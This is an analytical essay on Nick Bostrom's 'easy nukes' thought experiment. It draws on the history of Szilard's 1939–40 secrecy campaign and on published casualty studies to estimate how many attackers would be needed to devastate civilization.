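# The "Easy Nukes" Thought Experiment: What If Anyone Could Build a Nuclear Bomb?

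## What is the "easy nukes" thought experiment?

"Easy nukes" is a thought experiment about a world in which one person or a small group can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to illustrate a more general worry that some future invention might enable so many people to cause mass destruction that civilization could not survive. No such bomb exists, and physicists now know that the one he describes would not work. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed it.

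### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

The thought experiment starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard was in London and read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day. Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which both reactors and bombs depend on. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei.

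Szilard did not know in 1933 which element would behave this way, or whether any would. He mistakenly considered beryllium a candidate early on, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. Physicists eventually reached a fairly comforting answer. A bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is very difficult and expensive to produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

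Bostrom imagines that people could have made a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. This wouldn't work in reality, and he gives no mechanism for it. Everything else stays as it was in the 1930s, including the governments, the police and the wide availability of glass. In his imagined history, attempts at secrecy and confiscation fail, and many cities are destroyed. He concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

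This luck is relative to what people knew, since the laws of physics were the same before Szilard's walk as after it. Physicists went looking for a way to release nuclear energy without being able to tell beforehand whether it would take a vast industrial plant or a few household items. Expert intuition would not have helped either. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War and a former teacher of physics and chemistry at the naval academy, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

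Nielsen thinks our own survival has some force as an argument against easy nukes, but not against any that take deliberate design. The argument is that if nuclear explosions were that easy, one would surely have happened by accident long ago, and nobody would be here to wonder about it. But random natural processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, while people who understand the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones. Bostrom's particular bomb needs sheets of glass and batteries, which would not come together by chance, so the argument hardly applies to it.

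Nielsen also sketches a planet where something like easy nukes would be possible under real physics, which makes it a useful example. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers it. But a little oxygen and a hot enough spark would ignite the sand. The burning magnesium would then extract more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread as far as the sand did. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and after that anyone could start the fire. Such a planet might not, however, last billions of years without lightning or a meteorite igniting it.

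### The urn of inventions

Bostrom generalizes from the nuclear case by picturing human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some, including nuclear weapons, have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because there is no way to un-invent something.

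*How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe's magazine version of the argument, drops the phrase "by default" and defines a black ball as a technology that invariably destroys its inventors. The original paper's definition is better because the magazine's, taken literally, would make any discussion of remedies pointless, and both versions discuss remedies at length.

Bostrom finds no clear case of a civilization that has already drawn a black ball, meaning one destroyed by its own invention. He credits this to luck, since he sees little sign that people have been careful. Some peoples have lost their civilizations to inventions made elsewhere, as happened in the Americas and Australia once Europeans could cross oceans in force. Bostrom also concedes that the urn is a crude metaphor, because inventions depend on one another (no society is likely to have both jet planes and flint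 axes) and inventors often have some hint of what they are about to find.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. The careful version has a condition built into it. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the way the world is currently run, and he gives it three features:

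- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Global governance is limited. There is no dependable way to get states to solve a common problem when their vital security interests are at stake.
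- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would do things that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The "anarchy" here partly means that states can't stop every individual from committing crimes. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. A society can live with that failure rate as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

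Bostrom calls the few destructive actors the "apocalyptic residual". The motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, and curiosity about what would happen. In the easy nukes scenario, civilization could end even if each attacker wanted only to destroy one city and knew nothing of the others. Much of the argument depends on how many such people there are.

Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation". He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

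Losing 15 per cent of the world's people would be terrible, but it is well short of extinction, and some kind of civilization would survive. The hypothesis Bostrom states therefore requires less than a black ball that "destroys" civilization. He chose this lower threshold deliberately, because he wants to know how bad the consequences would have to be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and occasional region-wide destruction might be bad enough. His other version of the hypothesis is stricter and requires extinction or a permanent blighting of humanity's future.

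### How easy is too easy?

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes several ways a technology could be a "black ball," one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. It could give governments strong reasons to strike first, lead to billions of small harms that add up, or cause a catastrophe by accident during an experiment. Easy nukes is Nick Bostrom's model for another kind, the Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that civilizational devastation is extremely likely as long as policing and global governance remain weak, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." The devastation would come from the "apocalyptic residual," the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

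The more damage one incident does, the harder the technology can be to use and still qualify. Bostrom shows this trade-off with three variants of the story. In the table, yield means explosive energy, and a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, and a thermonuclear weapon, or H-bomb, can yield hundreds of times more.

| Variant | What it takes | What one success produces | Type-1 vulnerability? |
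|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone at all, one afternoon at the kitchen sink | A portable thermonuclear bomb | Definitely |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, a full year | One bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons | Perhaps not quite |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, a full year | A biological agent that can kill billions from a single release | Yes |

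The two "moderately easy" cases require the same labour but lead to different outcomes. With the small bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape, although a well-resourced terrorist organization, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001, would become a much greater threat. With the biological agent, a single team anywhere needs to succeed only once to destroy civilization, and he expects that to happen within a few years.

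The original easy nukes case depends instead on the number of attackers. Even if making one H-bomb were simple, a lone attacker would find it very hard to build hundreds and get them into hundreds of cities without being caught. Bostrom agrees that such a person probably could not devastate civilization. He claims that hundreds of people, acting separately, would each destroy at least one city. Physics cannot settle this claim because it is more about human behavior than about bombs.

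The story about Szilard does not specify how powerful the glass-and-battery bomb is, but the later discussion assumes an H-bomb big enough to destroy a whole metropolis. A Hiroshima-sized weapon would destroy only part of a big city, so it would take many more attackers to reach the 15 per cent threshold.

Under the definition, whether something is a vulnerability also depends on the society. The same recipe would not count as a Type-1 vulnerability in a world that could reliably stop everyone who tried to use it.

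### When a vulnerability opens and closes

In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability "opens" when someone discovers the easy method. In his imagined world, the glass and the battery would have worked just as well in 1850, when telegraph offices already used batteries, but the method endangered nobody then because nobody knew it.

The vulnerability "closes" if people develop some reasonably affordable technology that keeps nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilization regresses so far that it can no longer make the bombs. Even regress might not be enough if a stock of finished bombs survived. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable.

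A world can be permanently vulnerable without being ruined. Bostrom distinguishes closing a vulnerability from "stabilizing" the world against it, which means changing the semi-anarchic default condition enough to prevent the catastrophe while the dangerous technology remains available. His best-known proposal for stabilization is extremely thorough surveillance of everyone.

He writes cautiously that protective technology "may not be" possible in the case of nuclear weapons. He says this in a parenthesis and does not argue for it, which is a little surprising, because easy nukes would be only a temporary problem if a city could be cheaply protected.

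Bostrom treats the truth of the overall hypothesis as an open question, adding only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems about right given his evidence, since an invented case cannot make it more likely that a black ball exists. It can, however, undercut the inference that the next invention will be survivable because every one so far has been. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open and suggests a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever find a capability that makes the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range of views.

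### The bomb in the handbag

Others had the general idea before Bostrom, though Nielsen knows of no earlier in-depth analysis. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, points to a speech that Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A novelist had come closer to the easy nukes scenario three decades earlier.

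Wells (1914), in *The World Set Free*, describes an atomic war in the 1950s through a historian looking back on it. The historian explains that the energy people could command had grown for two centuries, and their power to destroy had grown with it, but "There was no increase whatever in the ability to escape." Armour and fortifications could not keep up. Before the war began, everybody knew that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. Destruction had become so easy that "any little body of malcontents could use it", and this was transforming "the problems of police and internal rule".

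Wells's account contains nearly all of Bostrom's case, including the trouble it makes for the police. The two differ in the bomb and in who uses it. Wells's bombs contain an invented artificial element, Carolinum, which is dangerous to make and handle, so people could not easily make them at home. His catastrophe also starts as a war between states, with aeroplanes dropping bombs on Paris and Berlin. Small groups become a threat later, when the shattered governments want peace but bands of patriots, adventurers and "political desperadoes" still hold the "simple apparatus" for setting off more explosions. Wells's solution is a single world government.

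Szilard read Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932, the year before his walk, and thought of it only as fiction. When he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934, he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he knew from Wells what the idea could lead to.

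## What would have happened after 1945?

The Admiralty patent was one of Szilard's first attempts to keep the chain reaction secret. Bostrom's imagined history starts with a much worse version of the same problem. In it, Szilard has realized that glass, metal and a battery are enough for a bomb, and he expects other physicists to work it out soon. He can ask them to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret.

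The real Szilard faced a milder version of this dilemma in 1939 and 1940. His experience is the closest thing to evidence of how the imagined history would begin.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and the versions he had in mind then would not have. They also suspected him of taking out patents for the money and found secrecy alien to science.

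At the end of 1938, scientists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. This made the matter urgent because uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, thought it meant assuming that the chain reaction would happen.

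On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was probably doing the same experiments. In an oddly tentative letter, Szilard explained that he might have to send a cable in some weeks and was writing so that Joliot-Curie would understand it. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own fission work, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came. In March, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published the news that fission releases neutrons.

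The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, who agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

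The effort nearly worked. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported it. Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington went along, although Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from the military. The organizers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

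Joliot refused. Weart found several reasons in the later recollections of Joliot's group. They disliked secrecy on principle. They could not believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If rivals published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it expected long before any bomb. They had also read in a mistaken American news release that the Washington group had already announced the key result. Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

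The Americans then gave up and published as well. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Szilard's second attempt to keep research secret went better. He had written to Joliot in July 1939 that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still set up "a sort of second line of defense". In early 1940 he withheld his own paper on how a reactor could work and talked a graduate student into withholding a thesis. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement showing that ordinary carbon would work in a reactor, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it would not work, and turned to a much rarer material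 they never had enough of.

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that pointed towards plutonium, though Turner did not realize it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner agreed to delay publication. Researchers at Berkeley still published a revealing paper in June because they had not seen its connection to fission. After protests, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to vet American fission papers, and within weeks the censorship was complete, without any government involvement.

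Nuclear physicists were a small profession, but they took about sixteen months from Szilard's first letter to Joliot to agree to keep quiet, and they agreed only when France was falling. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded that the West was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin, according to a profile of him by Scientific Russia, a science news site. Soviet intelligence already knew about the British and American projects. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, dates its first reports on them to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941.

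The censorship of 1940 did some good because the bomb depended on many separate discoveries, and a rival who lacked one of them could lose years. The delay also mattered because the war would end. A glass-and-battery bomb depends on a single idea that a curious student could test without a laboratory, and its danger would not end with the war. Even censorship as successful as Breit's would only postpone the leak.

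Bostrom points out that as more people become able to reveal a secret on their own, the chance that somebody does so approaches certainty. If 100 people know a secret, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 300 people, it is about 95 per cent. The leaker need not be malicious. Bostrom imagines banned physicists showing off to colleagues, and others publishing because they think the ban is wrong. He cites the American magazine *The Progressive*, which published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s partly to protest against secrecy.

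### What a leak would change

In real history, spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, helped the Soviet Union to test its own in 1949. Bostrom notes that it would have managed within another year or two without them. Many of the project's scientists believed that there was no secret to steal and that any technically advanced country could repeat their work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), an introduction to a book of essays that the federation had published in 1946.

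Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* observes that almost every other invention of the 1940s has spread throughout the world, but the bomb has not, even though states as poor as North Korea and Pakistan have shown that it can be done. Knowing how to make a nuclear weapon is of little use without fissile material. In the imagined history that obstacle is gone, so once the secret is out, anyone who learns it can build a bomb.

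### Before the war or after Hiroshima?

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard makes the discovery in the 1930s and, as in reality, warns President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein's help. The real letter was dated August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland. Bostrom then discusses whether the Supreme Court would accept a ban on physics research and mentions that spies would carry the secret to foreign governments, but he hardly considers what those governments would do with it during a world war.

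Governments that knew how to make easy nuclear weapons would presumably have used them. In reality, when the American government accepted Szilard's warning, it built the bomb as fast as it could and dropped it on two cities. Governments that could make bombs in a workshop would have had even less reason to wait. Every country at war could have made them, and so could resistance movements. A Polish group would have had little to gain from destroying Warsaw, but millions of foreign forced labourers were working inside Germany, and only a few of them would have been needed to destroy German cities.

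That war could easily have devastated civilization, but it would be a poor example of a Type-1 vulnerability, because armies would have caused most of the destruction for ordinary military reasons and the apocalyptic residual would hardly have mattered.

Starting the story just after Hiroshima gives Nielsen's claim a fairer test, because the great powers are at peace and governments still have their wartime police powers, censors and rationing offices. Nielsen places the imagined discovery in "the 1930s or 1940s", so his premise allows the later date.

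Secrecy, however, would have failed sooner. In 1939 Szilard could approach physicists one at a time because few people took the danger seriously. After August 1945 everyone knew that nuclear explosions were possible, and thousands of physicists had the training to look for an easier way to cause one. The public was also curious, and the federation's 1946 book sold 100,000 copies. In one of its essays, the physicist Edward Condon already discussed how small groups or individuals could do wildly disproportionate damage.

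Some people also had a motive for mass killing. In 1945 a group of Holocaust survivors called Nakam (Hebrew for "revenge") planned to kill six million Germans by poisoning the water supply of several cities. The plan failed when the British arrested their leader on his way back to Europe with the poison. With easy nukes, they would not have needed to transport anything unusual.

### The first destroyed cities

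Real governments were slow at this stage too. The American committee set up after Einstein's letter did very little for months. After the war, most of the Manhattan Project's scientists favoured putting nuclear energy under international control, but they had lost much of their influence. The administration and Congress wanted above all to protect the "secret".

In the imagined history, governments would have a stronger reason to act, but they would find it harder to justify acting because they would have to shut down a science without telling the public why. Bostrom expects that to fail. He thinks the will for more drastic measures, such as confiscating glass and batteries, would come only after the first few cities had been destroyed.

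The first attack would show everyone that the method worked. Bostrom calls such an act a "culturally salient affordance", which roughly means something everybody knows one can do. The absence of nuclear attacks in war since Nagasaki is less reassuring than it looks, because in 1945 no private person could have copied the attack, and for four years no other state could either. Bostrom instead compares the imitators' motives to those of malicious hackers, some of whom have held city services to ransom while others acted from ideology or curiosity. He grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear bomb than to carry out a cyberattack.

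He leaves out one likely consequence, which is that an anonymous attacker could start a war between states. If a nuclear bomb destroyed a city today, investigators would begin with a short list of states. With easy nukes, anyone could have built the bomb, and a government that lost a city in 1947 might well blame a rival power and retaliate.

People would also leave the cities, as Bostrom expects. Wartime Japan suggests he is right, since about 8.5 million people left its cities during the American bombing. They could go home when the war ended, but in the imagined history nobody could ever announce that it was safe to return. Each bomb would kill fewer people as the cities emptied, but the ports, factories and offices that a government needs would empty too.

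### The two endings

Bostrom describes two possible outcomes, the first of which he calls "the optimistic scenario". In it, bombs have destroyed many cities, fallout has ruined many other places, and people have abandoned the rest. Nobody uses electricity or glass. The authorities harshly punish possession of forbidden materials, for example by on-the-spot execution, and enforce the rules with well-paid informants, frequent raids on private homes and "continuous digital monitoring".

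The last item, continuous digital monitoring, doesn't fit because it needs a great deal of electricity and did not exist in the 1940s. Bostrom allows that a few guarded military depots might keep forbidden materials, but these could not run a surveillance network over a whole country. A state that gave up electricity would also lose the telephone, the telegraph and radio, so its police would have to rely on couriers and paper files. The optimistic ending would therefore require governments to carry out the most thorough policing in history with roughly eighteenth-century communications.

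In the pessimistic ending, law and order break down. Societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and famine and disease follow. The destruction stops only when nobody is left who can build a bomb from stored materials or scrap from ruined cities. People would still remember the method and, having seen what it could do, would pass it down the generations. As soon as a recovering society relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity, it would have the bomb again. Even if everybody forgot the method, physicists would eventually rediscover it.

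Taken literally, this means every recovery would stall at around the level of the early industrial revolution, because glassmaking is ancient and the first battery dates from 1800. I am not certain it would, because a small-scale farming society has few targets worth bombing, and survivors could pass down a taboo against the method along with the knowledge of how it works. But everyone would have to obey the taboo, and cities would become targets again as soon as they grew back.

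### Would governments last long enough?

The spread of the secret follows almost directly from the premise, because if one student can find the method, others can too. The destruction of some cities requires only the further assumption that some people would be willing to do it. Everything later, including both endings, is guesswork, because it depends on how governments and populations would behave under an attack unlike any in history.

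Even the real history is hard to interpret because, as Carl Robichaud said on the Clearer Thinking podcast, "we only have this one history to look at". Some people credit nuclear weapons with preventing great-power war over the past eighty years, while others point to the near misses and credit luck. It would be strange to be more confident about the late stages of an invented history than experts are about the causes of the real one.

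Bostrom writes that after nuclear attacks on a few cities, governments could "probably" find the political will to try confiscation. That seems plausible, but the attacks would also destroy the means of carrying it out, because ministries, police headquarters, broadcasters and railway junctions are mostly in the places an attacker would choose. An attack on a provincial city might strengthen a government, but one that destroyed the capital with the cabinet in it might bring the government down.

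Japan is again the best comparison. By August 1945 American bombers had attacked more than sixty Japanese cities, and most of Tokyo's ministries were working among ruins, but the state still functioned. When it surrendered, its armies across Asia largely obeyed the order to lay down their arms. So a well-organized state can lose much of its urban area within months and keep control. But Japan was fighting a foreign enemy, and its government could stop the bombing by surrendering. A government facing easy nukes would have nobody to surrender to, because the next attacker might be anyone, even a neighbor down the street. It would respond by sending police into frightened people's homes to confiscate their windows.

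It would also need time. Physicists took over a year to get a few dozen laboratories to keep quiet, even though most of the laboratories' leaders were sympathetic. Removing every battery and sheet of glass from a country would take far longer, and the attacks would continue meanwhile. A strong state might finish the job if attacks came once a year, but I doubt that any could if they came every week. Weak states would fail first, and their failure would threaten the others, since someone could build a bomb in a country with no working police and carry it across the border.

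### Rival blocs

Bostrom's endings leave out an intermediate possibility, in which several great powers each police their own part of the world. This is easiest to see with a less extreme invention. Suppose that in 1950 somebody had found a simple way to make a bomb from natural uranium, without the enrichment that real weapons require. This method is as fictional as the one using glass and a battery. Uranium is much scarcer than glass, and it comes from mines, which soldiers can guard, so usually only states, or rebels backed by a friendly state, would get it.

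Uranium deposits lie in North America, the Soviet Union, China, India and several parts of Africa, so no single government could have controlled them all. The powers already dominant in these regions would have had a strong reason to tighten their control. Britain and France might have held on to their African colonies for decades longer, with American support. The United States would have policed Latin America, while the Soviet Union and China would have policed their own neighbours. Each bloc would have searched ships, restricted trade with outsiders and punished any client state that went looking for uranium. The great powers would have justified this new age of empire as a way to stop the spread of nuclear bombs.

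The outcome would have depended largely on the Soviet Union and China. If they had kept bombs away from their allies, the blocs might have settled into a tense peace with an occasional nuclear explosion in a civil war. In the real Cold War, though, both sides armed rebels in each other's territory. If they had done the same in this scenario, nuclear weapons would have gone off regularly wherever the two sides competed, and the Western powers would have had to choose between attacking the suppliers and isolating themselves.

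Deterrence would have helped somewhat. In VICE's *What If Every Country in the World Had a Nuclear Bomb*, the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis says that people who expect more nuclear weapons to reduce war are probably right. He thinks the danger is long-term, because the bomb keeps the peace only "for some unknown period of time". That period might have been short in 1950. No country had intercontinental missiles and few had long-range bombers, so many new nuclear states could have attacked only by smuggling a bomb in, perhaps anonymously. A threat of retaliation is weak when nobody can tell who attacked. In their 1946 essays, the Manhattan Project scientists expected a similarly unstable world of several wary nuclear powers, and none of them foresaw the two-sided Cold War.

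If bombs could be made from glass and batteries, the blocs would have been much weaker. They'd have had no mines to guard, and a few rebels in a colonial port would have had the same weapon as the empire that ruled it. Empires also depend on ports, garrisons and administrative towns, which are good targets. I suspect most would have given up their distant territories within a few years and concentrated on policing their own populations. The result could still have been a handful of harsh, closed states rather than a world government or total collapse. Each state would have wanted to stop bombs at home but been tempted to let a few reach its rivals.

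## How many attackers would it take to ruin a civilization?

A strong state might survive one nuclear attack a year but probably not one a week, so the outcome of Bostrom's imagined history depends on how many people would use the bomb. He thinks hundreds plausibly would, acting separately.

He says this "almost follows" from the law of large numbers. In a large enough population, the share of people who do something will be close to the probability that a randomly chosen person does it. If one person in a million would destroy a city, a world of 8.2 billion people would contain about 8,200 such people, and chance would rarely change that total by more than a couple of hundred.

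But the law does not determine what the chance is. If it were one in a hundred billion, the world would probably contain nobody willing to do it. Bostrom therefore needs a second premise, that the chance is "small but appreciable". He supports this by pointing to the variety of human character. He thinks some fraction of people would choose any act, however immoral or self-defeating. Later he calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment could deter. He gives no data for that figure, even though a lot depends on it.

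### From attackers to deaths

Suppose the world has N people. A share p of them is willing to attack, a share a of the willing can get what they need, and a share s of those succeed. That makes N × p × a × s successful attacks. If each one kills k people, dividing the total deaths by N gives the share of humanity killed:

share killed = p × a × s × k

World population cancels out of the formula, because a larger population has proportionally more attackers as well as more people to kill. The formula assumes one bomb per attacker, so a person who sets off three bombs counts as three attackers.

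For k, we assume a "standard bomb" of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, that explodes at ground level in a city without warning and kills 100,000 people. This is a reasonable round number for a crowded city centre. *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon, Turco and colleagues, 2007) combines death rates from Hiroshima with modern population maps. It estimates that such a bomb, at a country's most densely populated spot, would kill between 76,000 people (in Britain) and 450,000 (in China) through blast and fire. Radiation would kill another 25,000 to 111,000, depending on the country.

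The easiest case for the attackers is when a and s are both 1, so that everyone willing has access and every attempt works. Reaching Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent then requires p = 0.15 ÷ 100,000, or 1.5 people per million. At one in a million, the bombs would kill 10 per cent of humanity.

The table shows the same calculation for a hydrogen bomb that kills a million people, and for a standard bomb in a much less crowded place, where it kills 6,000. The world population figures are 2.5 billion for 1950 and 8.2 billion for today.

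| Deaths per bomb | Willing attackers needed for 15 per cent | Bombs needed, 1950 | Bombs needed, today | Share killed if one person in a million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 25 per million | 62,500 | 205,000 | 0.6 per cent |
| 100,000 (standard bomb) | 1.5 per million | 3,750 | 12,300 | 10 per cent |
| 1,000,000 (hydrogen bomb) | 0.15 per million | 375 | 1,230 | 100 per cent |

The 100 per cent in the last row is obviously wrong. The formula treats k as a constant, but thousands of hydrogen bombs would not kill a million people each, because most of humanity doesn't live in big cities.

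The assumptions about access and success matter just as much. If only one willing person in ten could get the materials and half of their attempts failed, p would have to be twenty times higher, or 30 per million for the standard bomb.

### Running out of big cities

The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) counts about 12,000 cities, defined as places with at least 50,000 people and a density of at least 1,500 per square kilometre. So 12,300 standard bombs would be roughly one per city, and each would have to kill 100,000 people. Most could not, because about 81 per cent of the cities have fewer than 250,000 inhabitants, many of whom live well away from the centre.

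A nuclear bomb kills far fewer people in less crowded places. The death rates that Toon and colleagues used imply that a 15-kiloton ground burst over evenly populated ground would kill as many people as live within about 1.15 kilometres of it, an area of some 4.2 square kilometres. Killing 100,000 people would therefore take a density of about 24,000 per square kilometre, which only very crowded districts have. The bomb would kill about 6,000 people at the minimum density for a city, and only about 1,250 at the minimum for a town, which the United Nations puts at 300 people per square kilometre.

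A bomb can kill far fewer people at even the second-best target than at the best. In Brazil, a bomb exploded in the air over the most crowded area would kill 385,000 people, according to Toon and colleagues, while one over the second-best target would kill 266,000. The first few hundred attackers would therefore probably kill more people per bomb than the standard bomb does, and the last few thousand far fewer. If the average fell to 25,000 deaths per bomb, reaching the threshold would take 6 willing people per million and about 49,000 bombs.

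Hydrogen bombs are closer to Bostrom's scenario, in which each attacker destroys a whole metropolis. About 480 cities have more than a million inhabitants today. To kill 15 per cent of humanity with one bomb in each, attackers would have to kill an average of 2.6 million people per city. Very large bombs might do that, but attackers would have to hit nearly all of these cities.

Attackers who didn't coordinate would also waste bombs. If 480 people each picked one of the 480 cities at random, they would hit only about 63 per cent of them, because many would pick the same city as someone else. Real attackers would overlap even more, since many would hate the same capitals. Hundreds of attackers is therefore about the minimum needed to reach Bostrom's threshold of deaths, even with enormous bombs. His figure of one attacker per million people gives 8,200, which leaves a fair margin.

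The world of 1950 would have been harder to ruin in this way, although it would have taken fewer bombs. Only 20 per cent of its 2.5 billion people, about 500 million, lived in cities. Killing 15 per cent of humanity would have meant killing 375 million people, equal to three quarters of all city dwellers. Today, with 45 per cent of people in cities, it would take about a third of them. By the usual counts, only about 80 cities had more than a million people in 1950. Killing 375 million in those cities alone would have required an average of 4.7 million deaths in each, and hardly any were that big. Attackers would also have had to bomb smaller cities and towns, many of which would have been emptying by then.

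### The economy could fail first

Attackers could plausibly halve world GDP for over a decade, which is Bostrom's economic threshold, with far fewer bombs, because a bomb that kills 100,000 people can stop millions more from working. Toon and colleagues point out that economic activity is increasingly concentrated in megacities, and they expect people to indefinitely abandon any megacity contaminated with long-lived fallout.

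A hundred standard bombs would kill about 0.1 per cent of humanity. If they went off in the hundred most important ports, capitals and financial centres, the share of world output lost would be far larger than the share of people killed. Workers would also leave cities that had not been attacked, because no one could know which would be next.

Smoke from burning cities could add to the damage. Toon and colleagues also modelled a war in which two countries explode a hundred 15-kiloton bombs over each other's most populated areas, and found that the fires might disturb the global climate more than anything in recorded history. *Consequences of Regional-Scale Nuclear Conflicts*, by Toon, Robock and colleagues, reports that the disturbance could last a decade or more, which is about as long as Bostrom's economic threshold requires. Famine would then add deaths that the formula leaves out. Lone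 attackers would probably have a weaker effect on the climate, because a bomb on the ground sets fire to roughly half the area that one in the air does, and attacks spread over several years would put less smoke into the atmosphere at once.

Cities can also recover if the bombing stops, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. Both remained inhabited throughout, partly because bombs that explode in the air leave little local fallout. But nobody would invest much in rebuilding a port that anyone could destroy again. Any estimate of how many bombs it would take to halve world output for a decade is a guess, though a few hundred seems more realistic than twelve thousand. Bostrom's "hundreds of individuals" is easier to defend if ruin is measured by lost output than if it is measured by deaths.

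### Who has tried, and how often?

Bostrom's main examples are Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how Aum's leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe the cult had to bring about an apocalyptic war. The cult tried to acquire chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands. Aum's ambitions far exceeded its capabilities, and easy nukes would have given it the means to pursue them.

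These cases show that p is above zero, but two organizations among billions of people are too few to estimate it. They may also mislead in either direction. We know about Aum and al-Qaeda because they spent years and a lot of money pursuing weapons that were hard to get. Anyone who would destroy a city only if it took an afternoon would be missing from that record. On the other hand, many people talk about mass death and do nothing. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if millions of people would die, but he never sought the means to kill them.

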